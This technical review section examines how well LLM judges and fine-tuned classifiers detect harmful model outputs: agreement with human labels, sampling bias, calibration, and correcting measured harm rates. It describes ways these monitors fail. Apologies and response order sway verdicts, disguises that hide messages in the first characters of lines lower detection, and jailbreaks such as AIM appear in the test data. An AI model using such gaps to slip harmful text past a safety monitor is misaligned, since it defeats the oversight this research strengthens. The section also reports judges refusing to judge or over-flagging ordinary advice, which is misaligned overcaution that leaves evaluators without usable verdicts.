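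Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built such a system for content moderation. The judge answers with one digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive and 3 if the policy doesn't settle the case. The moderation team uses the last two to decide whether to find a senior reviewer or fix the policy. A second, much simpler model uses the token probabilities, the judge's stated confidence and any "inconclusive" answer to predict whether the verdict is right. Asking the judge to reason first inflated its confidence and made calibration worse.

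The cut-off for human review was chosen to minimise total cost on held-out labelled data. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an uncaught mistake, based on reviewers' pay and the business lost when customers leave. A review therefore saves money only if the verdict is more than 64% likely to be wrong, and reversing a yes-or-no verdict would then be cheaper than reviewing it. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, reviewing a yes-or-no verdict can save money only when a review costs less than half as much as a mistake.

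For dangerous material, missing a harmful text may be far worse than spending time on a review. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a review, a text is worth reviewing even when the judge gives it only a 2% chance of being harmful. The review cut-off then depends on whether about 2% of the texts with that score are actually harmful, and checking this takes many labelled texts from the range the judge rates as safe. Reviewing a random sample of the confident "safe" verdicts would supply those labels and catch some of the errors that never enter a queue of uncertain cases.

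## How well zero-shot verdicts match human labels

Four papers from 2026 report close agreement between zero-shot harm verdicts and human labels. The one-word judge in *When Do Model Internals Help?* matched a human reader on 98.6% of responses. The three-judge majority in *When Safety Speaks a Language* agreed with human labels about 94% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge Kumar and colleagues used, agreed 93% of the time. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

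Other studies found much less agreement. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found low to moderate agreement with people when models ranked three texts by harmfulness. In *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), 11 models judged which of two responses was safer and matched the human majority 62% to 71% of the time. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, but their six judges often contradicted one another, so some of the verdicts must have been wrong.

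| Study | What the judge assessed | Answer format | Human labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Do Model Internals Help?* | 624 responses to jailbreaks | one word | one author | 98.6% |
| *When Safety Speaks a Language* | 1,600 responses in eight languages | one word from each of three judges | number of people not given | about 94% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 200 responses | safe or unsafe | two authors, who settled their differences | 93% |
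| Zhou and colleagues | 185 responses in English, Chinese or a mixture | two YES/NO answers | one annotator | kappa 0.86 |
| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | 2,303 pairs of responses | the safer one, or a tie | three annotators per pair | 62% to 71% |
| Atil and colleagues | 984 sets of three responses | a rank from 0 to 3 for each | 17 pairs of students, one agreed answer per pair | overlap 0.53 to 0.60 |
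| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 356 English responses | Yes or No, with a one-line explanation | none | alpha between judges −0.04 (advice), 0.60 (violence) |

None of the four high-scoring studies reports how often two people agreed on the labels, and in two of them one person did all the labelling. The 98.6% therefore shows that a judge can apply one author's idea of harm very consistently, but not that other people would agree with the labels.

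### A rubric that may fit its own test set

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, an author read all 624 responses without seeing the automated labels and labeled 258 safe and 366 harmful. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, disagreed with nine of these labels. But the researchers scored all three versions of their rubric on these same responses.

| Rubric | Accuracy | Safe responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
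|---|---|---|---|
| Older StrongREJECT rubric | 90.5% | 29 of 258 | 30 of 366 |
| Second version | 96.0% | 24 of 258 | 1 of 366 |
| Third version | 98.6% | 6 of 258 | 3 of 366 |

Picking the best of three rubrics inflates the score a little, but luck is unlikely to explain a drop from 25 errors to nine. A bigger worry is that someone may have written the third rubric after reading the second one's mistakes. The third has special rules for role-play transcripts, including unfinished ones, and it names AIM, one of the two jailbreak techniques in the sample. The researchers don't describe how they arrived at these rules, so this is only a suspicion. If it is right, the score could fall below 98.6% on other jailbreaks.

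The older rubric's score is a more cautious estimate for unfamiliar material. Its 90.5% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.81, compared with 0.97 for the third version. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the older rubric may have scored lower for defining harm differently from the author who did the labelling.

### What balanced sampling does to the figures

Kumar and colleagues took 100 responses that GPT-4o-mini had classified as unsafe and 100 that it had classified as safe. The sample covered three models, three benchmarks and three stages of safety training. Two authors labelled every response without seeing the automated verdicts, then settled their disagreements. Their final labels were 112 unsafe and 88 safe.

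Thirteen of the judge's 14 errors were harmful responses that it labeled safe. They made up 13% of the responses it labeled safe, while only 1% of those it labeled unsafe were harmless. The researchers sampled responses by the judge's verdict, not by the true label, so these percentages aren't the false negative and false positive rates.

The difference matters when the judge flags few responses. The table shows what would happen if the share of flagged responses changed but the 13% and 1% did not.

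| Share the judge flags | Agreement with people | True harm rate | Share of harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the sample) | 93.0% | 56.0% | 12% |
| 20% | 89.4% | 30.2% | 34% |
| 10% | 88.2% | 21.6% | 54% |
| 5% | 87.6% | 17.3% | 71% |

Balanced sampling probably raised this judge's score by up to about five points. It also made the missed harm look less serious. Under these assumptions, a measured harm rate of 10% would be less than half the true rate, though Kumar and colleagues call their published rates mild underestimates.

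The assumptions are probably too harsh. The model from one of the three training stages had no safety training and may have produced much of the missed harm. A batch of mostly refusals would contain fewer harmful responses for the judge to miss. The 13% is also based on only 100 responses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. But we can't conclude from the balanced sample that the underestimate is mild.

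The sampling also complicates the comparison between judges. On the same 200 responses, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the human labels 91% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model, matched them only 82% of the time. GPT-4o-mini had flagged half of these responses and was almost always right about that half. If all 36 of Sonnet's mismatches were in the flagged half, Sonnet would match the human labels on 96.4% of a batch in which GPT-4o-mini flagged 10% of responses, compared with 88.2% for GPT-4o-mini. This is the most favourable case for Sonnet, and the published totals don't show how many of its mismatches were actually in that half.

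*When Safety Speaks a Language* has a similar problem. It compares the judges' majority verdict with human labels on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses in each of eight languages, but reports only the average agreement, 94%, so the balance between misses and false alarms is unknown. The measured harm rate for Hindi prompts in the study ranged from 10.9% for Gemma to 50.9% for Qwen. If 6% of the verdicts were wrong on each side, the judges would miss about a third of the harmful responses at Gemma's rate. The 94% is also for the majority vote of Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-30B, and any one of them alone might do worse.

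Zhou and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether each response refused and whether it gave operationally useful harmful content. The model answered only YES or NO to each question, with no reasoning. One person then labelled 185 responses without seeing the model's answers, from a sample that deliberately included extra unsafe responses. The model's labels matched the person's with a kappa of 0.86, and oversampling is a weaker explanation for that agreement.

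The researchers also ran GPT-4o as a second judge on 250 responses. The two judges agreed on 95.2% of them, but kappa was only 0.67. One flagged 21 responses and the other 19, with only 14 in common. Adding more unsafe responses to the sample would raise kappa to about 0.75 at most if the judges' agreement rates on safe and unsafe responses stayed the same, so something else must explain the rest of the gap. Sonnet may be a better judge than GPT-4o, or the human annotator may have shared Sonnet's view of borderline cases. Chance could also have contributed, given the small samples.

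Zhou and colleagues conclude that the judge's reliability is stable across languages. Its kappa with the annotator was 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in text that mixed the two. The Chinese and mixed-language groups had only 55 responses each, too few to tell whether the drop is real or due to chance.

### Clear cases, borderline advice and rankings

Agreement depends heavily on the subject of the text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked their judges whether GPT-4o-mini's responses were safe. Two judges gave the same verdict 92.0% of the time on 56 responses about violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. They agreed 73.8% of the time on 300 responses that dealt with advice in regulated fields such as finance, or with automated decisions about people.

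Even without human labels, these figures put an upper limit on the judges' average accuracy. When two judges disagree about a yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate can't be higher than the sum of their error rates. On the advice questions, the six judges disagreed 26.2% of the time, so their average error rate must be at least 13.1% and their average accuracy can't be above 87%. For the violence set, the limit is 96%.

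Much of the disagreement about advice seems to come from one judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the responses that gave advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges mostly labeled them safe. Neither verdict is obviously wrong, since the judges were asked only whether the response was safe. A more specific definition of "safe" would probably help more than a better model.

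The judges also overlooked what a response left out. In a manual check of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts, the researchers found answers that predicted someone's credit score in one sentence with no warning. In one case, the judge called the Hindi translation of a response unsafe for lacking a warning but passed the English original, which lacked one too. In other cases, it described a safety problem under "helpfulness" or "warnings" and still marked the response safe.

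Judges can score high even when the requests aren't clear-cut. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, they reached 94% on requests from a dataset of indirect and ethically ambiguous questions. The responses may still have been easy to judge, because an ambiguous question can get an obviously safe answer, such as a refusal. Checking this would require labels for how borderline each response was, and none of the four high-scoring studies breaks down its results that way.

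Ranking is harder than giving a verdict. Atil and colleagues gave prompts to three small models and had pairs of graduate students rank the outputs, with 0 for harmless and 1 to 3 for increasing harm. The students couldn't give two harmful outputs the same rank, even if they seemed equally bad. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B then ranked the same outputs without giving explanations. The researchers measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

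Claude had the highest overlap with the students, at 0.60, and Llama the lowest, at 0.53. Asking for reasoning first changed these figures by at most 0.02. The models agreed more with one another (0.70 to 0.79) than with people, and they rated fewer outputs harmful than the students did.

The study's conclusion that the models fall short of people is only partly convincing, because people also disagree on this task, and that explains much of the low agreement. Two experts ranked 85 of the sets, and their overlap with the students was 0.66. Claude's overlap with the students on those sets was about the same, at 0.67. Its overlap with the experts was lower, at 0.57, so the experts and students did share some judgments that Claude did not.

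The models also had less information than the students, because their prompt contained the three outputs but not the request that produced them. That is a serious handicap, since "Yes, that should work" could be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. These results are weak evidence of how well a 2026 model would judge one response if its prompt included the request.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's comparison task has the same limitation. Their judges had to pick the safer of two responses or declare a tie. A model could recognise every harmful response and still lose marks for ordering two harmless ones differently from the annotators. Guessing also succeeds less often with three answers than with two, so the 62% to 71% isn't directly comparable with the 93% for single responses. The judges were all 2023 or 2024 models.

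### Apologies and other surface features

A judge can match human labels for the wrong reason. Suppose a test set contains 100 refusals that all begin with an apology and 100 harmful responses, 10 of which also begin with one. A judge that labels every response beginning with an apology as safe and every other response as harmful will score 95%. If the next model tested begins half of its harmful responses with an apology, the same judge will miss half of them.

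Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether judges take shortcuts such as treating an apology as a sign of safety. They first paired each response with a copy that had an added apology. The apology shouldn't make the content any safer, so the correct verdict was a tie. In a second, more realistic test, they compared responses from two different models, added an apology to all of one model's responses, and measured how much that model's share of wins changed.

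The table gives the results in percentage points. Positive numbers favour the apology or, in the last column, the response shown first.

| Judge | Apology, copies of one response | Apology, different responses | Order, different responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 |
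| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

The first column makes the problem look worse than it is for most uses, because even a very slight preference can decide the answer when two responses are otherwise identical. The second column is more informative, and a shift of 10 to 15 points can still reverse a comparison between two models.

Other features had less effect. A made-up source generally counted against a response, by up to eight points in the realistic test. Longer wording and a friendly offer of further help changed the result by two points or less. Models that were larger or agreed more with people weren't reliably more resistant to these features, so neither size nor agreement can replace a direct test.

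The researchers chose the three judges in the best jury partly because two of them had opposite position biases. The jury was less sensitive to apologies and order than most single judges, but both still affected its verdicts. If all the members of a jury favoured apologies, combining their verdicts would not cancel that bias.

A single yes-or-no verdict has no order effect of this kind, and an added apology should change the verdict only when the response is close to the judge's cut-off. Nobody seems to have repeated the apology test on one-token verdicts from current models. In the closest newer study, Vishnubhotla and colleagues rewrote each advice response in ten styles, such as more formal, more cautious or shorter. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave two versions of the same response the same safety verdict 77.9% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 84.8% of the time. The other four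 judges were above 97%, but they called nearly everything safe, which left little room for disagreement between versions. Some changed verdicts may have been reasonable, since financial advice can be riskier when it is stated more confidently.

Judges can also flag text that sounds harmful but wouldn't help anyone cause harm. HarmMetric Eval, a benchmark for harm judges, includes responses that are irrelevant to the request or useless for carrying it out. If a prompt's only criteria are whether a text is offensive or encourages crime, the judge has no reason to rate such responses harmless. Atil and colleagues used criteria of this sort, and their three small models often produced repetitive nonsense. For a question about robbing someone, Llama-3.1-70B gave its highest harm rank to a response that mostly described a suitable time and place, and its lowest to a numbered plan that people had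 ranked most harmful.

The prompt in *When Safety Speaks a Language* tells the judge to treat incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical answers as safe, and the rubric in *When Do Model Internals Help?* does the same for unrelated answers. These instructions may partly explain the high scores in both studies, but neither study tested them separately.

People can also write text specifically to mislead a judge, and agreement on ordinary responses doesn't measure how well it would cope.

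### Correcting a measured harm rate

The correction in the first section follows from how flags arise. The judge flags harmful responses at the true positive rate and harmless ones at the false positive rate, so

measured rate = true rate × true positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

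That is how 12.5% became 10% in the 1,000-response example.

The correction removes bias but makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the judge flags 12.5% of 1,000 new responses, and its error rates were estimated from the original 100 harmful and 900 harmless responses. The 95% interval for the corrected rate is roughly 6.6% to 13.4%. If the error rates came from only 10 harmful and 90 harmless responses, it would be about 3% to 17%. A published correction should therefore include an interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the error rates and the measured rate.

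A second method starts from the judge's verdicts. People label a random sample of the flagged responses and another of the passed ones, and the estimate is

true rate = share flagged × share of flags that are harmful + share passed × share of passes that are harmful

In the example, 80 of the 125 flagged responses and 20 of the 875 passed ones are harmful. The overall harmful share is therefore 0.125 × 0.64 + 0.875 × 0.023, which is again 10%. Kumar and colleagues' sample suits this method, but putting their 13% and 1% into the first formula as if they were error rates would give a wrong answer.

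The shares in the second method depend on how common harm is, so the labels have to come from the batch whose harm rate is being estimated. The first method still works when harm becomes rarer or more common, as long as the judge remains as likely as before to catch a harmful response and to pass a harmless one.

That condition often fails. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful responses about violence and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, but catches only 50% of harmful financial advice and wrongly flags 2% of harmless advice. If 10% of the financial advice is harmful, the judge will flag 6.8% of all the advice. Correcting that figure with the error rates for violence gives 6.2%, which is further from the true 10% than the uncorrected figure.

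When harm is rare, a judge's false positives can make up most of the measured attack success rate. *When Do Model Internals Help?* reports that its judge had a false positive rate of 2.3% and a true positive rate of 99.2% on the 624 responses. The base models had an average attack success rate of 41.1% under AIM, which the formula corrects to 40.0%. After safety training on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, the measured rates were 2.7% under AIM and 1.7% under the other jailbreak. The formula corrects these to 0.4% and −0.6%, but a true rate cannot be negative.

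One likely reason is that the 624 responses came from the base models. Their harmless responses probably included hard-to-judge cases such as unfinished role-play, while the trained models may mostly have given plain refusals, which the judge rarely flags. The estimated false positive rate also rests on only six errors, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. Setting the negative estimate to zero would hide the problem, but labelling a few hundred of the trained models' own responses would help tell these explanations apart.

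Researchers need to recheck a judge's error rates whenever the language, the kind of harm, the model that wrote the responses, the judge version or the prompt wording changes. In the earlier tests, wording alone could nearly triple a harm rate. Comparing two models requires a separate labelled sample for each, because of the problem with shared error rates that Fiedler described.

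## What a fine-tuned classifier gains and loses

A team with enough human labels can use them to train a model to give the verdicts, as well as to measure a judge's errors. The resulting classifier may still answer with one token, but it has learned from labelled examples that its answer should start with that token and which verdict each text should get.

### What the training changes

For each training example, the model reads the prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token more probable. The standard measure of error, the loss, is −ln(p), where p is the probability of the correct token. To reduce the loss, each step raises the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability.

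The judge in the earlier example gave "The" a probability of 0.35, "1" 0.30 and "0" 0.24. If people labelled that text harmful, the loss is −ln(0.30), or 1.20, and the training step pushes "1" up with a strength of 0.70, "The" down with 0.35 and "0" down with 0.24. Training pushes "The" down on every example, so the model soon learns to open with a verdict. It pushes "0" down on texts labelled harmful and up on those labelled harmless, so the model can reduce the loss further only by learning what separates the two groups, including the labellers' habits and mistakes.

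Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B as a harm classifier in *Llama Guard*. Meta's red team labelled 13,997 prompt-response pairs, and three-quarters were used for training. The classifier writes "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token, and lists any violated categories on a second line. A program can use the probability that the first token is "unsafe" as a harm score, though later tests found that such classifiers are often overconfident.

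Trained classifiers almost always produce a verdict that a program can read. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of how one way of speeding up language models affects their safety, ran Llama Guard 3 on 213,816 responses and got only one unreadable verdict, in which the classifier had written a stray "m" before "unsafe". A general model that hasn't been trained as a classifier can do far worse. Qwen3-8B opened with a verdict on only half of one set of quality comparisons.

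Llama Guard's prompt also contains the policy, as a numbered list of categories. The researchers wanted the classifier to read that list rather than just recognise familiar kinds of harm, so in some training examples they deleted the violated category and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so the classifier couldn't memorise them. This training may have only a limited effect, since the judges that Alloula and colleagues tested, including three fine-tuned classifiers, mostly kept to familiar definitions of harm.

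### Training on one's own labels

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence for training. Its judges saw an unsafe request and a response, and decided whether the response fulfilled or refused the request. The benchmark has 440 requests on 44 topics. For each one, the researchers collected eight responses to the plain request and eight to altered versions, such as translations. Six of the authors labelled all 7,040 responses, and 30.4% counted as fulfilment. The researchers trained judges on 2,640 of the labels and tested them on the other 4,400.

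The table gives Cohen's kappa with the human labels. In the third column of results, the prompt included labelled responses to the same request.

| Judge | Instructions only | Reasoning first | Labelled examples in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.789 | 0.749 | 0.796 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.534 | 0.396 | 0.607 | 0.838 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.715 | 0.321 | 0.743 | 0.825 |
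| Llama-3 8B | 0.390 | −0.508 | 0.006 | 0.808 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.539 | 0.604 | 0.136 | 0.810 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.544 | 0.433 | −0.545 | 0.812 |

Fine-tuning raised all five of the models in the table that received it to a kappa of at least 0.808, only slightly above the 0.789 that GPT-4o reached without it. If the judges flagged about as many responses as the people did, these two kappas correspond to roughly 92% and 91% accuracy. The difference in time was larger. GPT-4o took about 260 seconds to judge one model's 440 responses, while the fine-tuned Llama-3 8B took about 10. The untrained Llama-3 8B took 12 seconds, so the speed came from the model's size, and fine-tuning made a model of that size accurate enough to use.

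Having the models reason before giving a verdict lowered agreement for five of the six and raised GPT-4o's time to about 1,200 seconds. Including examples in the prompt helped the three stronger models a little and hurt the three small ones badly.

Llama-3 8B's kappa of −0.508 mostly reflects how often it refused to judge. When asked to reason, the model often reacted to the unsafe request inside the prompt and declined to give a verdict. Xie and colleagues counted each refusal as a disagreement with the human label, and enough of these push kappa below zero. They give this explanation only for Llama, but it probably applies to Gemma's −0.545 too, since a version of Gemma without refusal training scored 0.639 with examples in the prompt.

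Ready-made safety classifiers did much worse than the models trained on the benchmark's own labels. WildGuard scored 0.606, HarmBench's classifier 0.525, Llama Guard 2 0.390 and MD-Judge 0.360. A simple search for refusal phrases scored 0.373. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, reached 0.746 after training on the benchmark's labels, and took only four seconds.

This is likely because the ready-made classifiers were trained for a different task. SORRY-Bench includes topics such as legal advice, where a full answer counts as fulfilment, but a classifier trained to detect crime and violence may reasonably label that answer safe. The results support training a classifier on labels that match the task, but not replacing a strong general model with whichever classifier is available.

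The test also favours the trained judges. Each of the 440 requests has six labelled responses in the training set and ten in the test set, and the same six people labelled everything. A classifier could learn how these people labelled responses to a particular request, which wouldn't help with a new one. GPT-4o improved by only 0.007 when its prompt included labelled responses to the same request, so this may not explain much of the gain, although a model can learn far more from training than from a few examples in a prompt. A stricter test would keep some topics out of training and use new annotators.

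Fewer labels may be enough for a narrow task. *HarmMetric Eval* reports that a small model trained on 300 samples beat HarmBench's classifier on the paper's own benchmark. Here too, the same researchers chose the training samples and designed the test, so the classifier may simply have learned their definition of harm.

### General models against ready-made classifiers

Many teams have no labelled data and have to choose between prompting a general model and downloading a classifier. Biskupski and Kleber compared 37 general models with five fine-tuned judges on 534 items labelled by one person. All five fine-tuned judges had a lower average F1 score than Qwen2.5 7B, a general model of similar size or smaller, and ShieldGemma performed close to chance. The best general judge, GPT-4o with reasoning, scored 0.96.

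The averages include tasks the classifiers were not trained for, such as spotting text that could damage a brand. Granite Guardian beat Qwen2.5 7B in four of the six categories within its intended use. The classifiers also used an adapted general-purpose prompt, which may have lowered their scores, while Qwen2.5 7B could write an explanation before its verdict. So the study shows that these classifiers adapt poorly to new tasks, but it is weaker evidence about how well they do the tasks they were built for.

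Newer classifiers vary widely in accuracy. In tests of harmful responses in *REALGUARD*, Liu and colleagues found F1 scores of 81.3% for Qwen3Guard 8B and 79.2% for its 0.6B version, with both set to treat borderline content as harmful. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, scored 64.4%, slightly below Llama Guard 3, and caught only 52.5% of the harmful responses. A newer or larger classifier is therefore not a safe choice without testing. Accuracy also depends on the kind of text being judged. *TRACE* (2026) found that most classifiers judge requests more accurately than responses, and do worst on the reasoning a model writes before its response.

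Some newer classifiers read a policy supplied at the time of use and reason about it before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two, which OpenAI fine-tuned from its general gpt-oss models. In the main test, a model had to apply several policies to each text, and its answer counted as correct only if every verdict was right. Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 32.1% to 43.6% and the larger model's from 32.5% to 46.3%. GPT-5 with reasoning, a much stronger general model, scored 43.2%.

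These percentages look low because a text counts as correct only if the model is right on every policy. For example, a model that judged each of ten policies correctly 92.6% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right on only 46% of texts. The policies were OpenAI's own and may have resembled those used in training. On ToxicChat, a public set of real user requests, GPT-5 scored slightly higher than both trained models (an F1 of 81.0%, against 79.9% and 79.3%).

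In the newer *AdaGuard* paper, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B version of Google's Gemma 4 to check user requests against a list of policies, and compared it with other classifiers and two general models. The general models returned a verdict for each policy in a structured format, so the comparison doesn't test one-token answers. The table gives F1 scores in percent and the average time per request.

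| Judge | Average of six test sets | SORRY-Bench | XSTest | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 74.6 | 59.1 | 88.8 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.7 | 58.2 | 93.2 | 1.44 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 90.5 | 94.1 | 89.4 | 8.12 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 82.0 | 83.9 | 83.0 | 62.97 |
| AdaGuard 4B, no reasoning | 89.3 | 92.9 | 87.3 | 2.64 |
| AdaGuard 4B, always reasons | 89.7 | 89.6 | 91.7 | 11.55 |
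| AdaGuard 4B, decides when to reason | 90.3 | 95.8 | 90.0 | 7.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b (general) | 87.4 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 17.08 |
| Gemma 4 26B (general) | 90.3 | 90.1 | 94.5 | 3.91 |

With no training for the task, Gemma 4 26B matched the best AdaGuard setting, came within 0.2 points of OpenAI's classifier, and was faster than both. AdaGuard's advantage is that it did nearly as well with only about 4 billion parameters. Without reasoning, AdaGuard was faster than Gemma 4 26B and scored only one point lower.

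The older classifiers fell furthest behind on SORRY-Bench, whose topics go well beyond their training. Without that set, WildGuard's gap to Gemma 4 26B shrinks from 11.6 points to 7.6. On XSTest, where harmless requests sound dangerous, WildGuard beat every other classifier in the table.

Average F1 scores can also hide a tendency to flag too much. SORRY-Bench and HarmBench contain only unsafe requests, so a classifier that flags everything scores 100% on them. Such test sets are common. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares 35 classifiers on 19 groups of tests, and seven of the groups contain no harmless items.

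Even when a test includes harmless texts, they may be too easy to tell from harmful ones. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) set ShieldGemma's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of harmless texts. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of the harmful requests, depending on their source, when the harmless texts were everyday instructions, but only 15% to 31% when they were XSTest's dangerous-sounding requests.

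Users of a classifier that writes out its reasoning may also want that reasoning to be right. *ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that tests should check whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from it. High agreement with human labels doesn't establish either.

### When the outputs are unfamiliar

A fine-tuned classifier can be less accurate on texts that differ from its training data. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) tested this with four fine-tuned judges: Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and HarmBench's classifier. The judges assessed responses from four open models to 100 HarmBench requests, sent either plainly or with one of several attack methods. People rated each response from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

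The main comparison used equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each attack and model, so guessing would score 50%, and many results were close to that. On responses to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. A different cut-off wouldn't have helped much. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks, and guessing would score 0.5.

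The choice of responses limits what these figures mean. Labelling every response would have cost too much, so the researchers kept only those that StrongREJECT, another fine-tuned judge, had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge should find easy to classify, but also every harmful response that StrongREJECT had missed.

Suppose an attack produces 10,000 responses. StrongREJECT passes 9,000 of them, all harmless, and flags 1,000, of which 220 are harmful. A second judge also passes the 9,000 but guesses at random on the other 1,000, so it flags 110 harmful responses and 390 harmless ones. Its accuracy is 50% on the 1,000 responses StrongREJECT flagged and 95% on all 10,000. The paper's conclusion that judges are little better than a coin flip therefore applies only to the difficult responses.

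The paper's warning about attack success rates is better supported. In the same example, the harm rate measured with the second judge is 5.0%, when the true rate is 2.2%. The error grows when an attack makes many attempts and counts as successful if any response is flagged. A judge with a 1% false positive rate has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 100 independent harmless responses. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false positives.

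The paper describes its 6,642 responses as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but these percentages appear to be swapped, because it counts 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones. So nearly four in five of the responses StrongREJECT flagged were harmless according to the human labels.

Combining several of these judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best raised average accuracy to 70%, but a benchmark this restricted could leave out important kinds of harm. The study didn't test a general model as a zero-shot judge, so it provides no evidence that one would have done better.

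Agent records, which log what an AI agent did, are another kind of unfamiliar text. *BraveGuard* (2026) tested judges on a collection of them called ASSE-Safety. Qwen3Guard, trained on ordinary prompts and responses, caught 15.8% of the unsafe records and had 48.2% accuracy. A version trained further on agent records caught 63.9% and had 67.4% accuracy.

Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, caught 98.3% of the unsafe records, but its overall accuracy was only 55.2%. The published figures imply that about 55% of the records were unsafe and that the model also flagged nearly all the safe ones, so flagging every record would have been about as accurate. Neither the ready-made classifier nor the small general model was useful here, and training helped when it used the right kind of text.

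Changing how a response is written can cause similar failures. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven classifiers on Chinese responses to harmful requests, with most of the responses disguised in one of 21 ways. No classifier both caught the largest share of unsafe responses and had the lowest false positive rate. All seven caught a smaller share under two related disguises, which hide a message in the first characters of lines or other units of text.

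### What each option costs

Labelling time depends on how many people read each item. If a label takes 30 seconds, SORRY-Bench's 2,640 training labels would take 22 hours. Padhi and colleagues had three people label each of 7,000 prompt-response pairs for the first round of Granite Guardian's training data, which would take 175 hours at the same speed.

Harmful examples can also be hard to find. When Padhi and colleagues ran an early version of their classifier on 11,000 further responses, it flagged only 409. A random sample of such responses would be mostly harmless, so a team would have to label many of them to get enough harmful examples.

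Measuring a zero-shot judge's error rates takes human labels, and fine-tuning a classifier takes additional labels for training. Computing can cost little compared with this extra labelling. For example, Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard for 500 steps on one machine with eight GPUs.

A trained classifier saves money when it replaces a larger model. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* measured 50 to 90 milliseconds per text for classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, 100,000 texts take between 1.4 and 2.5 hours. An untrained model of the same size would need about as long for a one-token verdict on the same prompt. (Timings from different studies aren't comparable. Llama Guard 3 took 0.83 seconds per request in the AdaGuard tests, which used different hardware and software.)

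Whether the saving covers the cost of labelling depends on how many responses are judged. Xie and colleagues put the cost of a slow GPT-4o pass over 440 responses at about $3. If their 2,640 training labels had cost 50 cents each, or $1,320, the saving would have covered that after 440 passes, or about 194,000 responses, ignoring the small cost of running the classifier. The break-even point would be higher if GPT-4o gave short verdicts, which cost less than reasoned ones. A benchmark that tests dozens of models on thousands of altered requests can reach such numbers, but a single study of a few models usually won't.

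The two kinds of judge can also work together. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its slower reasoning model should assess. Suppose a classifier takes 0.07 seconds per text and passes on 5% of a million texts to a model that takes 8 seconds per text. Run one after another, the two stages take about 131 hours, against more than 2,200 hours if the slower model assesses every text. But the slower model cannot catch harmful texts that the classifier misses, so the classifier's cut-off has to be low.

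When the policy changes, a zero-shot judge needs only a new prompt, though earlier tests showed that it may not follow an unusual definition. A classifier with a fixed policy needs more training. It usually needs new labels too, unless the old ones are detailed enough to derive the new verdicts from them.

A classifier that reads the policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, is a compromise. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends the model for nuanced subjects, for developers with too few labelled samples, and for cases where explainable labels matter more than speed.

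Fine-tuned classifiers are often easier to reproduce, because their owners can keep the exact weights. Open general models such as Gemma 4 26B have the same advantage. A provider can update or withdraw a commercial model, which was one reason Xie and colleagues looked at smaller open models. In addition, Schwinn and colleagues found that sending commercial services harmful requests to judge often led to account suspensions.

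### Training a classifier on a general model's labels

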